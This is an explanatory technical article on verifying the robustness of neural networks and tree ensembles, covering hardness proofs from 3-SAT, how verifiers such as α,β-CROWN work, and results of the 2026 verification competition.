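# Can neural networks be trained to be easy to verify? The evidence from decision trees and from networks

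## What verifying a model means, and what would make a model easy to verify

Verifying a machine-learning model means proving that it has a stated property for every input in a given set, or finding an input in that set that breaks the property. Most research on verification concerns classifiers, which are models that assign each input to one of several classes. The property studied most is that small changes to an input don't change the class the model assigns. Interest in this property dates from about 2013, when two groups independently showed that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an input could flip a classifier's output. Researchers call an input altered in this way an adversarial example. A guarantee that none exists near a given input would be useful in a car's vision system or a spam filter, but for models of useful size, proving this often takes too long. Some researchers write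 faster verification programs. Others change the training, hoping to make models easy to verify, and then have to ask what they gave up to do so.

### Local robustness, and why attacks cannot establish it

Take a classifier f, an input x₀ whose correct class is y₀, and a perturbation budget ε, the largest change an attacker may make to the input. The classifier is locally robust at x₀ if

f(x′) = y₀ for every x′ with ‖x′ − x₀‖ ≤ ε.

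The double bars denote the size of the change. Work on neural networks mostly uses the L∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single component of the input. The alternatives are the L1 norm (the sum of the sizes of the changes), the L2 norm (ordinary length) and the L0 norm (the number of components that change).

The formula requires the output to be correct as well as constant, because x₀ is itself one of the allowed x′. In *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023) call constancy alone "stability". Once a model is in use, nobody knows y₀, so a verification program can prove only stability. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that if the model is confidently wrong about an input, a valid proof may show only that it remains wrong throughout the neighbourhood.

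Testing cannot verify a model, because there are too many x′ to check. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, consists of 3,072 whole numbers between 0 and 255. A budget of ε = 2/255 lets each number change by up to 2 in either direction, so a single photograph can have up to 5³⁰⁷² possible x′, a number with more than 2,000 digits.

An attack is a program that searches this set for a change that flips the output, usually by following the model's gradients. It does far better than random sampling. But it is a heuristic, and when it finds nothing, an adversarial example may still exist. The history of the field bears this out. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven of them owed their apparent strength to gradients that misdirected the search,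 while the adversarial examples were still there. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, met the same problem six years later. A standard suite of attacks left their copy of the defence with 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, and an attack adapted to the defence cut that to 11%. (An earlier version of their evaluation erred in the other direction: a bug had let the attack exceed the budget.)

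A network can survive a strong attack without being robust. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks to misclassify ten chosen points each while resisting attack everywhere else. They then attacked the networks with 1,000 random restarts of 5,000 steps each, and with the standard suite of attacks. The attacks missed 206 of the 260 planted adversarial examples. On the two networks where the researchers measured the distance, the planted points lay on average less than a thousandth of a unit from inputs that the network classified correctly, inside budgets of 0.5 and 0.2. The result doesn't show how common such points are in ordinary networks, because the researchers built these networks to hide them.

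### A tree, an ensemble and a network

A decision tree compares one feature of the input at a time with a threshold and goes left or right until it reaches a leaf, which holds the output. Suppose a tree outputs −1 if x₁ ≤ 10. Otherwise, it outputs −1 if x₂ ≤ 5 and +1 if x₂ > 5. The input (12, 7) gets +1. With ε = 1 in the L∞ norm, x₁ stays between 11 and 13 and x₂ between 6 and 8, so only the +1 leaf is reachable and the tree is robust at (12, 7). With ε = 2, it is not robust there, because (10, 7) is within range and gets −1. For any single tree, listing the reachable leaves is enough to determine whether it is robust at a given input.

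A tree ensemble combines the outputs of several trees, by vote or by sum, so listing the leaves of each tree separately is no longer enough to verify it. In an example simplified from Calzavara and colleagues, three trees with one threshold each decide by majority vote. The first outputs +1 when x₁ > 10, the second when x₁ ≤ 12, and the third when x₁ ≤ 17. At x₁ = 11 with ε = 2, an attacker can change x₁ to any value from 9 to 13. Values up to 10 flip the first tree and values above 12 flip the second, so neither tree is robust alone. The ensemble is still robust, because no value flips both trees and no value in the range flips the third. To establish this, a verifier has to determine which leaves of different trees a single input can reach together, and a hundred trees with eight leaves each have 8¹⁰⁰ combinations of leaves.

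A neural network passes its input through layers of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the values before it and applies a fixed function to the result. In a ReLU network that function is max(0, z), which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns all others into zero. A very small network might have one input x, two neurons a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x), and the score s = 1.5 − a − b. It outputs class A when s is positive and class B otherwise. At x = 0 the score is 1.5. If ε = 1, x can range from −1 to 1, and the score is lowest at either end, where it is 0.5, so the network is robust at x = 0. A program has to work this out without using the fact that s equals 1.5 minus the absolute value of x.

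### Complete and incomplete verifiers

A verifier is a program that takes a model, an input and a budget and returns a proof of local robustness, a counterexample, or no verdict, which *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) codes as 1, −1 and 0. For networks, verification depends on the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If the smallest margin over all allowed inputs is positive, the network is robust on those inputs. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) describes a complete verifier as one that computes this minimum exactly and an incomplete verifier as one that computes a lower bound on it.

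Incomplete verifiers are fast, and their proofs are valid, but they may fail to prove a true property. Interval bound propagation takes the least computation of these. It works layer by layer, computing a range that must contain each neuron's value for every allowed input. In the small network with ε = 1, both a and b lie between 0 and 1, so s is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. This bound is too low to prove the property, because the calculation treats the two neurons as if both could be 1 at once, which never happens.

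Complete verifiers always reach the right verdict if they have enough time. Most current ones for networks use branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases, bounds each case, and splits again wherever the bound is too loose. In this example, one split is enough. If x ≥ 0, then b is 0 and s is at least 0.5; if x ≤ 0, then a is 0 and s is again at least 0.5. But each neuron that may be either on or off within the budget can double the number of cases, so k such neurons may require 2ᵏ cases. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, for deep networks, complete verifiers suffer from exponential running time and incomplete ones from lost precision.

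Standard accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs for which a verifier has proved local robustness. The true share of robust inputs lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, and the gap between those two figures can be wide for large models. Certified accuracy also depends on the verifier. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) stresses that an incomplete verifier rejects some inputs on which the model is robust, and that different verifiers can give quite different figures for the same model. A complete verifier with a time limit has the same problem to a lesser degree.

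All this assumes that the verification software is correct. Zhou and colleagues ran established verifiers on their planted examples, and three of them (α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou) wrongly reported some of those inputs as robust. The errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from a shared library that mishandled one type of layer, and the library's developers then fixed the bug.

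### What "NP-hard" and "polynomial time" promise

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of its input. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a polynomial-time algorithm can check a proposed proof that the answer is yes. For trees and ReLU networks, deciding whether an adversarial example exists within ε of x₀ is in NP, because one can check a proposed example by running the model on it. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Researchers proved that exact verification is NP-hard for tree ensembles in 2016 and for ReLU networks in 2017.

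NP-hardness excludes a polynomial-time algorithm only if P ≠ NP, that is, if some problems in NP have no such algorithm. Complexity theorists widely believe this, but as of December 2026 nobody had proved it. Even if P ≠ NP, the result concerns the worst case. It means that every polynomial-time algorithm must fail on some network, which need not resemble any network that someone has trained. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow notes that P ≠ NP could coexist with solvers that work well on the problems people care about, and that P = NP could come with an algorithm too slow to use. A polynomial bound therefore does not guarantee speed unless the power is small. Hardness for a whole class also does not imply hardness for its subclasses. Calzavara and colleagues start from this gap, since the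 negative result for arbitrary tree ensembles leaves open whether some restricted kind is easier to verify.

### Three meanings of "easy to verify"

A class of models is *provably easy* if someone has proved a polynomial bound on the time a complete verifier needs for every model in the class and every input. Single decision trees qualify because a complete verifier can check them in time proportional to the number of nodes. If the verifier didn't have to be complete, every ReLU network would also qualify, because interval bound propagation runs in polynomial time on all of them, although it may end without a verdict.

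A model is *easy to bound* if bounds that take little compute are tight enough on the inputs of interest. The two-neuron network is easy to bound at ε = 0.5, where each neuron lies between 0 and 0.5, the score is at least 0.5, and a single pass proves robustness. It is not easy to bound at ε = 1. Tightness depends on the weights, the input and ε, and the architecture does not guarantee it. Certified training, which minimises a computed upper bound on the worst-case loss or an estimate built from one, aims to produce networks that are easy to bound, but De Palma reports that it still reduces standard accuracy considerably. Networks trained on the output of attacks resist attack well, but verifiers fail to certify them in reasonable time. Being robust and being easy to bound are separate properties, and Brau and colleagues also give the opposite case, a linear classifier for which anyone can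 compute the exact distance from an input to the decision boundary, but the distances are tiny.

A model is *quick in practice* if a complete verifier finishes soon on a set of test inputs. This measurement depends on the verifier, the hardware and the time limit. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) needed 1,311 hours to verify a group of CIFAR-10 networks with a limit of 1,000 seconds per input. Verifying the same networks with a limit of 100 seconds took 208 hours, and the best available trade-offs between standard and certified accuracy were the same. Short running times on past inputs also don't bound the running time on the next one, whereas a proof for the whole class of models does.

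### Why ease has to come with accuracy

A classifier that outputs the same class for every input is easy to verify in all of these senses. Calzavara and colleagues use it to explain why stability is not enough, because it is stable against every attacker but has no predictive power. One of their datasets, Webspam, has a 70/30 split between its two classes, so a classifier that always outputs the larger class has standard and certified accuracies of about 70% at any attack budget.

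Anyone who claims to have made models easier to verify therefore has to report standard accuracy, certified accuracy and the computation needed for verification together, for a stated budget, verifier and time limit. One set of figures per training method is not really enough, because most methods have a setting that trades standard accuracy against certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues found that comparisons at a single setting had made recent progress in certified training look larger than it was. They also want the field to aim for verification that takes little computation, rather than use ever longer time limits to certify a few more inputs, as it has tended to do.

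Tree ensembles are the natural comparison for neural networks. Exact verification is NP-hard for both, and complete verifiers for both run out of time or memory as the models grow. For ensembles, however, Calzavara and colleagues found a restricted class that is provably easy to verify, and a way to train models in that class with a loss of standard accuracy they consider acceptable.

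## 2016–2017: exact verification is proved NP-hard for tree ensembles and for neural networks

Both hardness proofs start from 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three variables or negated variables with "or", for example (x₁ or not x₂ or x₃). The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. Each proof gives a polynomial-time method, called a reduction, for turning any formula into a model, an input and a budget such that an adversarial example exists exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment. A polynomial-time complete verifier would therefore also solve 3-SAT in polynomial time.

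### One tree is easy, many trees are not

Each leaf of a decision tree corresponds to a box, meaning one range of values for each feature. The tree described earlier, which outputs +1 only when x₁ > 10 and x₂ > 5, has three boxes, and two of them output −1. From the input (12, 7), an attacker can reach one of these by lowering x₁ by 2 and the other by lowering x₂ by 2, so the tree is robust at (12, 7) for every L∞ budget below 2. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, showed that one pass through the tree finds the smallest successful attack. Each split changes only one end of one range, so a program that updates the distance to the current box as it descends takes time proportional to the number of nodes. Single trees are also easy to verify under the other norms, because one can find the nearest point of a box feature by feature.

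Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) prove hardness for tree ensembles in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, which appeared at a conference in 2016. They build one small tree for each clause and read xᵢ > 0.5 as "true". For (x₁ or not x₂ or x₃), the tree first tests x₁ and outputs 1 if x₁ > 0.5. Otherwise it tests x₂ and outputs 1 if x₂ ≤ 0.5. Otherwise it tests x₃ and outputs 1 if x₃ > 0.5. If all three parts of the clause are false, the tree outputs −m, where m is the number of clauses.

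The ensemble adds up the outputs of its m trees. A satisfying assignment gives a total of m, and any other assignment gives at most (m − 1) − m = −1. The total is therefore positive for some input exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment. This becomes a question about local robustness when every feature of x₀ is 0.5 and ε = 0.5 in the L∞ norm, because the attacker can then reach every assignment. The point x₀ represents the assignment "all false". If that assignment satisfies the formula, the problem is already solved. Otherwise, x₀ gets a negative total, and the ensemble is robust at x₀ exactly when the formula has no satisfying assignment.

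Each of these trees has four leaves and is trivial to verify alone. Verifying the ensemble is hard because the trees share features, so an attacker who lowers x₂ to make one clause true may make another false.

### Trees with a single split

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *On ℓ_p-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees*, found that when every tree is a decision stump, meaning it has one split and two leaves, whether the problem stays hard depends on the norm.

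A stump looks at one feature, so the total score of an ensemble of stumps is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature. Under an L∞ budget, an attacker may move each feature independently by up to ε. A verifier can therefore find the worst value of each function separately and add the results. Andriushchenko and Hein gave this polynomial-time method in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (2019). An L0 budget limits how many features an attacker may change, but not the size of each change, so the verifier computes how far each feature alone could lower the score, sorts these reductions and adds up the largest, up to the number of features allowed.

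Under the L1 and L2 norms, all features share one budget, and the attacker must choose how to divide it. Suppose the score is 9 and three stumps can lower it. The first lowers it by 7 once x₁ has risen by 6. The second lowers it by 5 once x₂ has risen by 5, and the third does the same for x₃. With an L1 budget of 10, an attacker who starts with the biggest drop has 4 left, which is too little for another, so the score stays at 2. Changing x₂ and x₃ instead uses the whole budget and lowers the score to −1.

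This is the knapsack problem, which involves choosing items of the greatest total value without exceeding a weight limit. Wang and colleagues turned any knapsack problem into an ensemble of stumps by making each item's weight the amount of perturbation budget needed to reach a threshold and its value the resulting drop in score. Verifying stump ensembles is therefore NP-complete (both NP-hard and in NP) for every Lp norm with finite p above 0. Knapsack is one of the easier NP-hard problems, since an algorithm that fills in a table solves it quickly when the weights are small whole numbers. Wang and colleagues used a rounded version of that algorithm as a fast incomplete verifier. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) uses a related proof to show that verification is NP-hard under L0, L1 and L2 budgets even for boosted ensembles with the large-spread property, which researchers introduced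 in 2023 to make verification easy.

| Model | L∞ budget | L0 budget | L1 or L2 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tree | linear time | linear time | linear time |
| Ensemble of stumps | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Ensemble of deeper trees | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

### Few trees or few features

Chen and colleagues described more precisely why verification takes so long for ensembles of deeper trees under an L∞ budget. They draw a graph with one node for every leaf whose box the attacker can reach, and join two nodes when their boxes overlap. Two leaves of the same tree never overlap, so an ensemble of K trees gives a K-partite graph, with one group of nodes per tree and no links inside any group. If every two boxes in a collection overlap, then all of them share a point, which is not true of discs, for instance. A set of K nodes that are all joined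 to one another therefore corresponds exactly to a combination of leaves, one from each tree, that a single input can reach.

The earlier example of three trees voting on x₁ shows how this works. At x₁ = 11 with ε = 2, the reachable leaves are x₁ ≤ 10 and x₁ > 10 in the first tree, x₁ ≤ 12 and x₁ > 12 in the second, and x₁ ≤ 17 in the third. The graph links every pair of these leaves from different trees except x₁ ≤ 10 and x₁ > 12, which cannot both hold. Flipping both of the first two votes would require that pair, so the ensemble is robust.

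Listing all such sets takes at most O(nᴷ) or O((2Kn)ᵈ) steps, whichever is smaller, for K trees with up to n leaves each and d features. Verification therefore takes polynomial time if the number of trees or the number of features is fixed. The second bound holds because the trees together cut each feature's axis into at most Kn pieces, and so cut the input space into at most (Kn)ᵈ cells, and the output is constant in each cell. For a hundred trees with eight leaves each, (2Kn)ᵈ is about 2.6 million when d = 2 and about 10³² when d = 10. With 29 or more features, it exceeds 8¹⁰⁰, the number of ways to pick one leaf from each tree.

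Ensembles used in practice often have hundreds of trees and many features, so neither bound helps much. Chen and colleagues therefore built an incomplete verifier for them that uses the same graph and can stop at any time with a valid bound. On an ensemble of 200 trees trained to recognise handwritten digits, it took 12.6 seconds per image, while the exact method of Kantchelian and colleagues took around ten minutes.

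### The reduction for neural networks

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, gave the corresponding proof for ReLU networks. They write 1 for true and 0 for false, so that "not x₂" becomes 1 − x₂, and the clause (x₁ or not x₂ or x₃) becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − (x₁ + (1 − x₂) + x₃)),

where ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The assignment x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1, x₃ = 0 makes all three parts false. The inner sum is 0, the ReLU outputs 1, and the clause evaluates to 0. With x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, x₃ = 1, all three parts are true. The sum is 3, the ReLU receives −2 and outputs 0, and the clause evaluates to 1. Thanks to the ReLU, the result is 1 whether one, two or three parts are true. A final neuron adds up the clauses, and its value is m exactly when all m of them are true.

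This works only if every input is 0 or 1, but a network accepts any real number. For example, no assignment satisfies the formula (x or x or x) and (not x or not x or not x). At x = ½, however, both clauses evaluate to 1 − ReLU(1 − 1.5) = 1, so the network's output would wrongly indicate that a solution exists. The construction therefore needs extra neurons that exclude values between 0 and 1.

The neurons that Katz and colleagues added for this purpose did not work. They compute max(0, δ − x) + max(0, x − 1 + δ) for a very small δ and require the result to lie between 0 and δ. At x = ½ both terms are 0, so the test accepts exactly the kind of value it should exclude. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, pointed this out and replaced the expression with

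max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½,

which equals the distance of x from ½, minus ½. Between 0 and 1 it is negative, and it is zero only at 0 and at 1, so requiring it to be zero leaves only those two values. Katz and colleagues repaired their own proof in a slightly different way in an extended version. Nobody had seriously doubted the theorem.

Sälzer and Lange also closed a gap in the argument that the problem is in NP. A proposed adversarial example might have too many digits to check in polynomial time, so they instead use a list of which ReLU neurons are on as evidence. With that list fixed, the network is a linear function, and linear programming can decide in polynomial time whether some allowed input matches the list and breaks the property.

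They then showed that one hidden layer is enough for hardness. For a formula with n variables and m clauses, one can write their network as a score

s(x) = n/2 − Σᵢ |xᵢ − ½| + Σⱼ ReLU(1 − Lⱼ(x)),

where Lⱼ is the sum of the three parts of clause j, and two ReLU neurons compute each absolute value. For inputs between 0 and 1, the first two terms together are zero when every xᵢ is 0 or 1 and positive otherwise. The last term is zero when every clause is true at such a point, and positive when one is false. So s is never negative, and it is zero exactly at the satisfying assignments. Let the network output class A when s is positive and class B otherwise. At the centre, where every xᵢ is ½, the score is n/2 and the class is A. The network is locally robust there with ε = ½ in the L∞ norm exactly when the formula has no satisfying assignment.

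Sälzer and Lange proved that the general problem remains NP-hard even when every weight and bias must be zero, one fixed positive number or one fixed negative number, though their proof uses networks with more layers.

### The reduction as a test for verifiers

The annual competition for network verifiers uses a construction of this kind to test its entrants. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark, SAT ReLU, which consists of 100 networks made from random 3-SAT formulas. Half of the formulas are satisfiable. They have 2 to 100 variables and up to five clauses per variable. A formula with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with v inputs, one hidden layer of c + 2v neurons and two outputs, one for the clauses and one that rejects inputs other than 0 and 1. The correct verdicts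 are known in advance, so the benchmark can reveal verifiers that give wrong answers.

Four of the thirteen verifiers (α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, Vibecheck and Bright) gave the correct verdict on all 100 networks, with time limits that averaged at most 3.6 minutes per network. Others did much better on either the satisfiable or the unsatisfiable half. NNV and n2v found a satisfying input for all 50 satisfiable formulas but proved none of the 50 unsatisfiable ones, where a proof has to exclude every assignment.

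These successes don't conflict with NP-hardness, and random formulas with a hundred variables are small by the standards of programs built for 3-SAT.

### Few inputs, few layers or few unstable neurons

Tree ensembles are easy to verify when the number of features is fixed. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) studies how far this holds for ReLU networks. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is linear on each. With d inputs, ℓ layers including the output layer, and at most w neurons in any hidden layer, there are at most about w^((ℓ−1)d) regions. A verifier can list them and solve a linear program on each. Its running time is then w^((ℓ−1)d) times a polynomial in the length of the problem's description, which is polynomial when both d and ℓ are fixed.

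It is a weak kind of polynomial, because the power grows with d. A better algorithm would run in time f(d) · poly(N), where N is the length of the description and f may be any function, so that more inputs multiply the time without raising the power of N. Theorists call a problem with such an algorithm fixed-parameter tractable. A problem that is hard for any of the classes W[1], W[2] and so on almost certainly has no such algorithm. Froese and colleagues proved that for every fixed ℓ ≥ 2, deciding whether any input gives a positive output is W[ℓ−1]-hard with respect to d. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in 2^o(n) time, the power of w must grow at least in proportion to d when ℓ is fixed, and at least in proportion to ℓ when d is fixed. If the hypothesis holds, listing the regions is essentially the best possible method in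 the worst case.

Verifying a neural network is NP-hard even with a single input if the number of layers is unlimited. Two neurons per layer are enough to fold the input range in half, so the number of linear pieces can double with every layer. By contrast, an ensemble of K trees on one feature has at most Kn pieces to check, however deep the trees are.

Froese and colleagues also proved that approximating a network's largest output within any constant factor is NP-hard. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time incomplete verifier can guarantee bounds within a fixed factor of the true maximum on every network.

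Sälzer and Lange observed that verification takes polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons is bounded, because a verifier can try every combination of on and off neurons and solve one linear program for each. A linear function can replace any neuron that provably stays on or stays off for all allowed inputs, so only the remaining, unstable neurons count. If there are k of them, at most 2ᵏ linear programs are enough, which is about a million for k = 20 and about 10¹⁸ for k = 60. But k depends on the input and the budget as well as the weights, so a network with few unstable neurons around most test images may have many around others.

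When k = 0, the network is linear within the budget. According to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), several standard verification problems are in P for networks whose weights are known exactly and whose neurons all apply the identity function, because each problem reduces to a linear program. If each weight may vary within a tolerance, verifying even these networks is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, which is at least as hard as any problem in NP.

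### Hard networks and trained networks

The networks in these proofs are artificial. In Sälzer and Lange's construction, the score at a satisfying assignment is exactly zero, and a tiny change to one weight could make it positive or negative. Hard networks might therefore depend on a precise alignment of weights that training would never produce. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, tested this possibility by letting an adversary choose a network and then adding random noise to every weight and bias.

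The proof uses the fact that it is NP-hard even to distinguish satisfiable 3-SAT formulas from those in which every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses false. Soltanalian encodes these formulas in networks with one hidden layer so that the largest output is at least m/60 above the threshold in the first case and at least m/60 below it in the second. Noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005, shifts the output by an amount that also grows with m but stays below this margin, except with probability at most e^(−m/8), so the noise almost never changes the verdict. Therefore, no complete verifier can have an expected running time, averaged over the noise, that is polynomial for every starting network, unless randomised algorithms can solve all of NP in polynomial time.

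This rules out one general reason for expecting trained networks to be easy to verify. It doesn't show that they are hard, as Soltanalian states, because the noise is added to a network that an adversary chose. The first proofs also left open whether trained models are hard to verify. Kantchelian and colleagues noted that ensembles from common training methods might be easy to attack optimally in practice. Katz and colleagues expected poor performance in the worst case, yet they proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU neurons, many of which never had to be split into two cases. The theory of fixed parameters doesn't explain that success, because these networks have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, which gives a bound of 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹, on the number of regions.

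The hard examples indicate what a training method would have to prevent. In the hard tree ensembles, every tree that tests a given feature uses the same threshold, 0.5. Keeping the thresholds of different trees well apart excludes every such ensemble in which two trees share a feature, and the 2023 method uses a rule of this kind. In the hard one-layer networks, every hidden neuron is unstable at the chosen budget. Verification remains hard even if networks are limited to one hidden layer or to a small set of weights, and Sälzer and Lange concluded that useful classes of networks with polynomial-time verification were unlikely to exist. A strict limit on the number of unstable neurons would allow verification in polynomial time, but the limit would have to hold around every input, and the network would still have to classify well.

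## How large a network can be verified, from 2017 to 2026

In 2017, Katz and colleagues verified properties of the neural networks in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system has 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU neurons. Each network takes five numbers that describe the relative position and speeds of two aircraft and computes a score for each of five turn advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. The properties cover whole regions of the input space, unlike local robustness, which covers only the surroundings of one input. One property requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed threshold whenever the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Some proofs took seconds, others took days, and some runs never finished.

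The 2026 competition for network verifiers reused the same 45 networks, with ten properties, for a total of 186 instances. Each instance consists of one network, one property and one time limit. According to Ladner and colleagues, three verifiers solved all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds each, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, often took only about two seconds. This gain comes partly from graphics processors (GPUs), which now do most of the arithmetic, and partly from better algorithms.

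### How a leading verifier works

A group led from the University of Illinois develops α,β-CROWN. It attacks the network first, then computes bounds, and then splits the problem into cases, and it stops as soon as it has a verdict. A small example shows what each step contributes. Take the score

s = 2.5 − max(0, x + y) − max(0, x − y),

where x and y may each lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and the network outputs class A when s is positive. The lowest score is 0.5, at x = 1, so the network always outputs class A on this set.

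The attack follows the gradient towards lower scores and ends at x = 1 with a score of 0.5. It finds no counterexample, so the verifier then computes bounds.

Interval bound propagation would let each neuron reach 2, which gives s ≥ −1.5. Linear bound propagation is more precise because it bounds each neuron by straight lines that still depend on the inputs. Suppose the weighted sum z that enters a ReLU neuron lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above it. Then

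αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l) for every α from 0 to 1.

In the example, both sums range from −2 to 2, so the upper line is z/2 + 1. The two neurons together are at most (x + y)/2 + 1 + (x − y)/2 + 1 = x + 2. The y terms cancel, which could not happen with plain ranges, so s ≥ 0.5 − x ≥ −0.5. This bound is better than −1.5 but still too low for a proof.

Both neurons in the example lower the score, so only the upper lines matter. For a neuron that raises the score, the verifier uses the lower line, whose slope α can be any value between 0 and 1. Every such slope gives a valid bound, but a poor choice makes the bound looser. To tighten it, α,β-CROWN adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent, much as training adjusts weights.

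The verifier uses branch and bound when the best linear bound is still negative. It picks an unstable neuron and treats "off" and "on" as separate cases. If x + y ≤ 0, the first neuron outputs 0, and s is at least 2.5 − (x − y)/2 − 1, which is never below 0.5. This proves the first case, although the second neuron is still unstable. If x + y ≥ 0, the first neuron outputs exactly x + y, and the bound is still −0.5 at x = y = 1, so the verifier splits the second neuron too. With both neurons on, s = 2.5 − 2x ≥ 0.5. With only the first on, s = 2.5 − x − y ≥ 0.5. The proof therefore needs three cases instead of all four combinations of on and off. On a real network with hundreds of unstable neurons, a proof is possible only if the bounds prove nearly all branches after few splits.

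The β in the name is a multiplier used to apply the condition that defines a case. Where z ≥ 0, subtracting βz from the score s can only lower it, for any β ≥ 0. A lower bound on s − βz over the whole input set is therefore also a lower bound on s for the inputs with z ≥ 0. The verifier also adjusts β by gradient ascent. This is faster than solving a linear program for every case, because linear programs run poorly on GPUs. Bound propagation is mostly matrix multiplication, so a GPU can process a large batch of cases at once. α,β-CROWN also adds cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that exclude impossible combinations of neuron states, and for small networks it can use a mixed-integer programming solver.

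### The results of the 2026 competition

The competition's regular track had 3,373 instances, grouped into 24 benchmarks of related instances. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University built one entrant, SuperSimple, as a baseline to find out how many instances need no advanced method. It runs an attack, then linear bound propagation with and without optimised slopes, but it doesn't use branch and bound to split a problem into cases. It solved 1,551 instances, or 46%, without a GPU. Compared with α,β-CROWN, it found about 85% as many counterexamples (1,007) but only about 27% as many proofs (544). This suggests that branch and bound matters mainly for proofs, and that simple attacks find most of the counterexamples that any entrant finds.

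One benchmark, safeNLP, inflates both totals. It accounts for 1,080 of the 3,373 instances, and its networks have 128 hidden neurons and 30 inputs. α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 and the baseline solved 823. Without safeNLP, their solve rates fall to 91% and 32%. The official ranking avoids this distortion because it weights every benchmark equally.

Vibecheck, a new tool, came second with 3,108 instances solved. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which mostly ran the model Opus 4.8. Vibecheck combines bound propagation, optimised slopes and a branch-and-bound solver for GPUs. It had or shared the top score on 15 of the 24 benchmarks. The organisers found no wrong answers from it, but penalised α,β-CROWN for one wrong answer. An older verifier from the same university, nnenum, solved 1,378 instances. It uses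 no GPU and entered about half of the benchmarks.

Coding agents have evidently made it much easier to build a strong verifier, but they have not yet enabled verifiers to prove more. Vibecheck and α,β-CROWN each produced 139 proofs on the TinyImageNet benchmark, and they produced 125 and 127 respectively on CIFAR-100. The two programs use largely the same techniques and got nearly the same results, which suggests that the networks and the techniques limit verification more than the quality of the code does.

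### Why a 94% solve rate does not mean that large networks are verifiable

The teams that propose benchmarks choose the networks, the perturbation budgets and the time limits. The organisers cap the total running time, nominally at six hours per benchmark, so a proposer has good reason to pick problems that some verifier can finish. The table lists Ladner and colleagues' results for seven of the benchmarks, in order of network size.

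| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Solved by α,β-CROWN | Solved by the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP text classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 | 823 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 | 92 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 | 33 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 | 35 |
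| Image generators | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 | 0 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 of 18 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The image generators have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, which are a distance and four random numbers that vary the picture. The property to verify is that a vehicle in the generated picture appears at about the requested distance. With so few inputs, a verifier can split the input set into smaller boxes. Halving each input's range gives 32 boxes for five inputs, but 2³⁰⁷² for a CIFAR image. α,β-CROWN also solved every instance for a set of specially structured networks with two inputs and up to 67 million parameters.

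VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, is the largest network in the competition. Some of its 18 instances allow only one pixel to change, while others allow changes to as many as all 150,528 input values. Changing one pixel affects only a small patch of the first layers, so few neurons become unstable. α,β-CROWN proved 15 of the instances in 9 to 27 seconds each and needed 1,051 to 1,103 seconds for each of the other three. Two other verifiers, PyRAT and NeuralSAT, proved the same 15 and none of the other three. Those three were probably harder because they allow more pixels to change.

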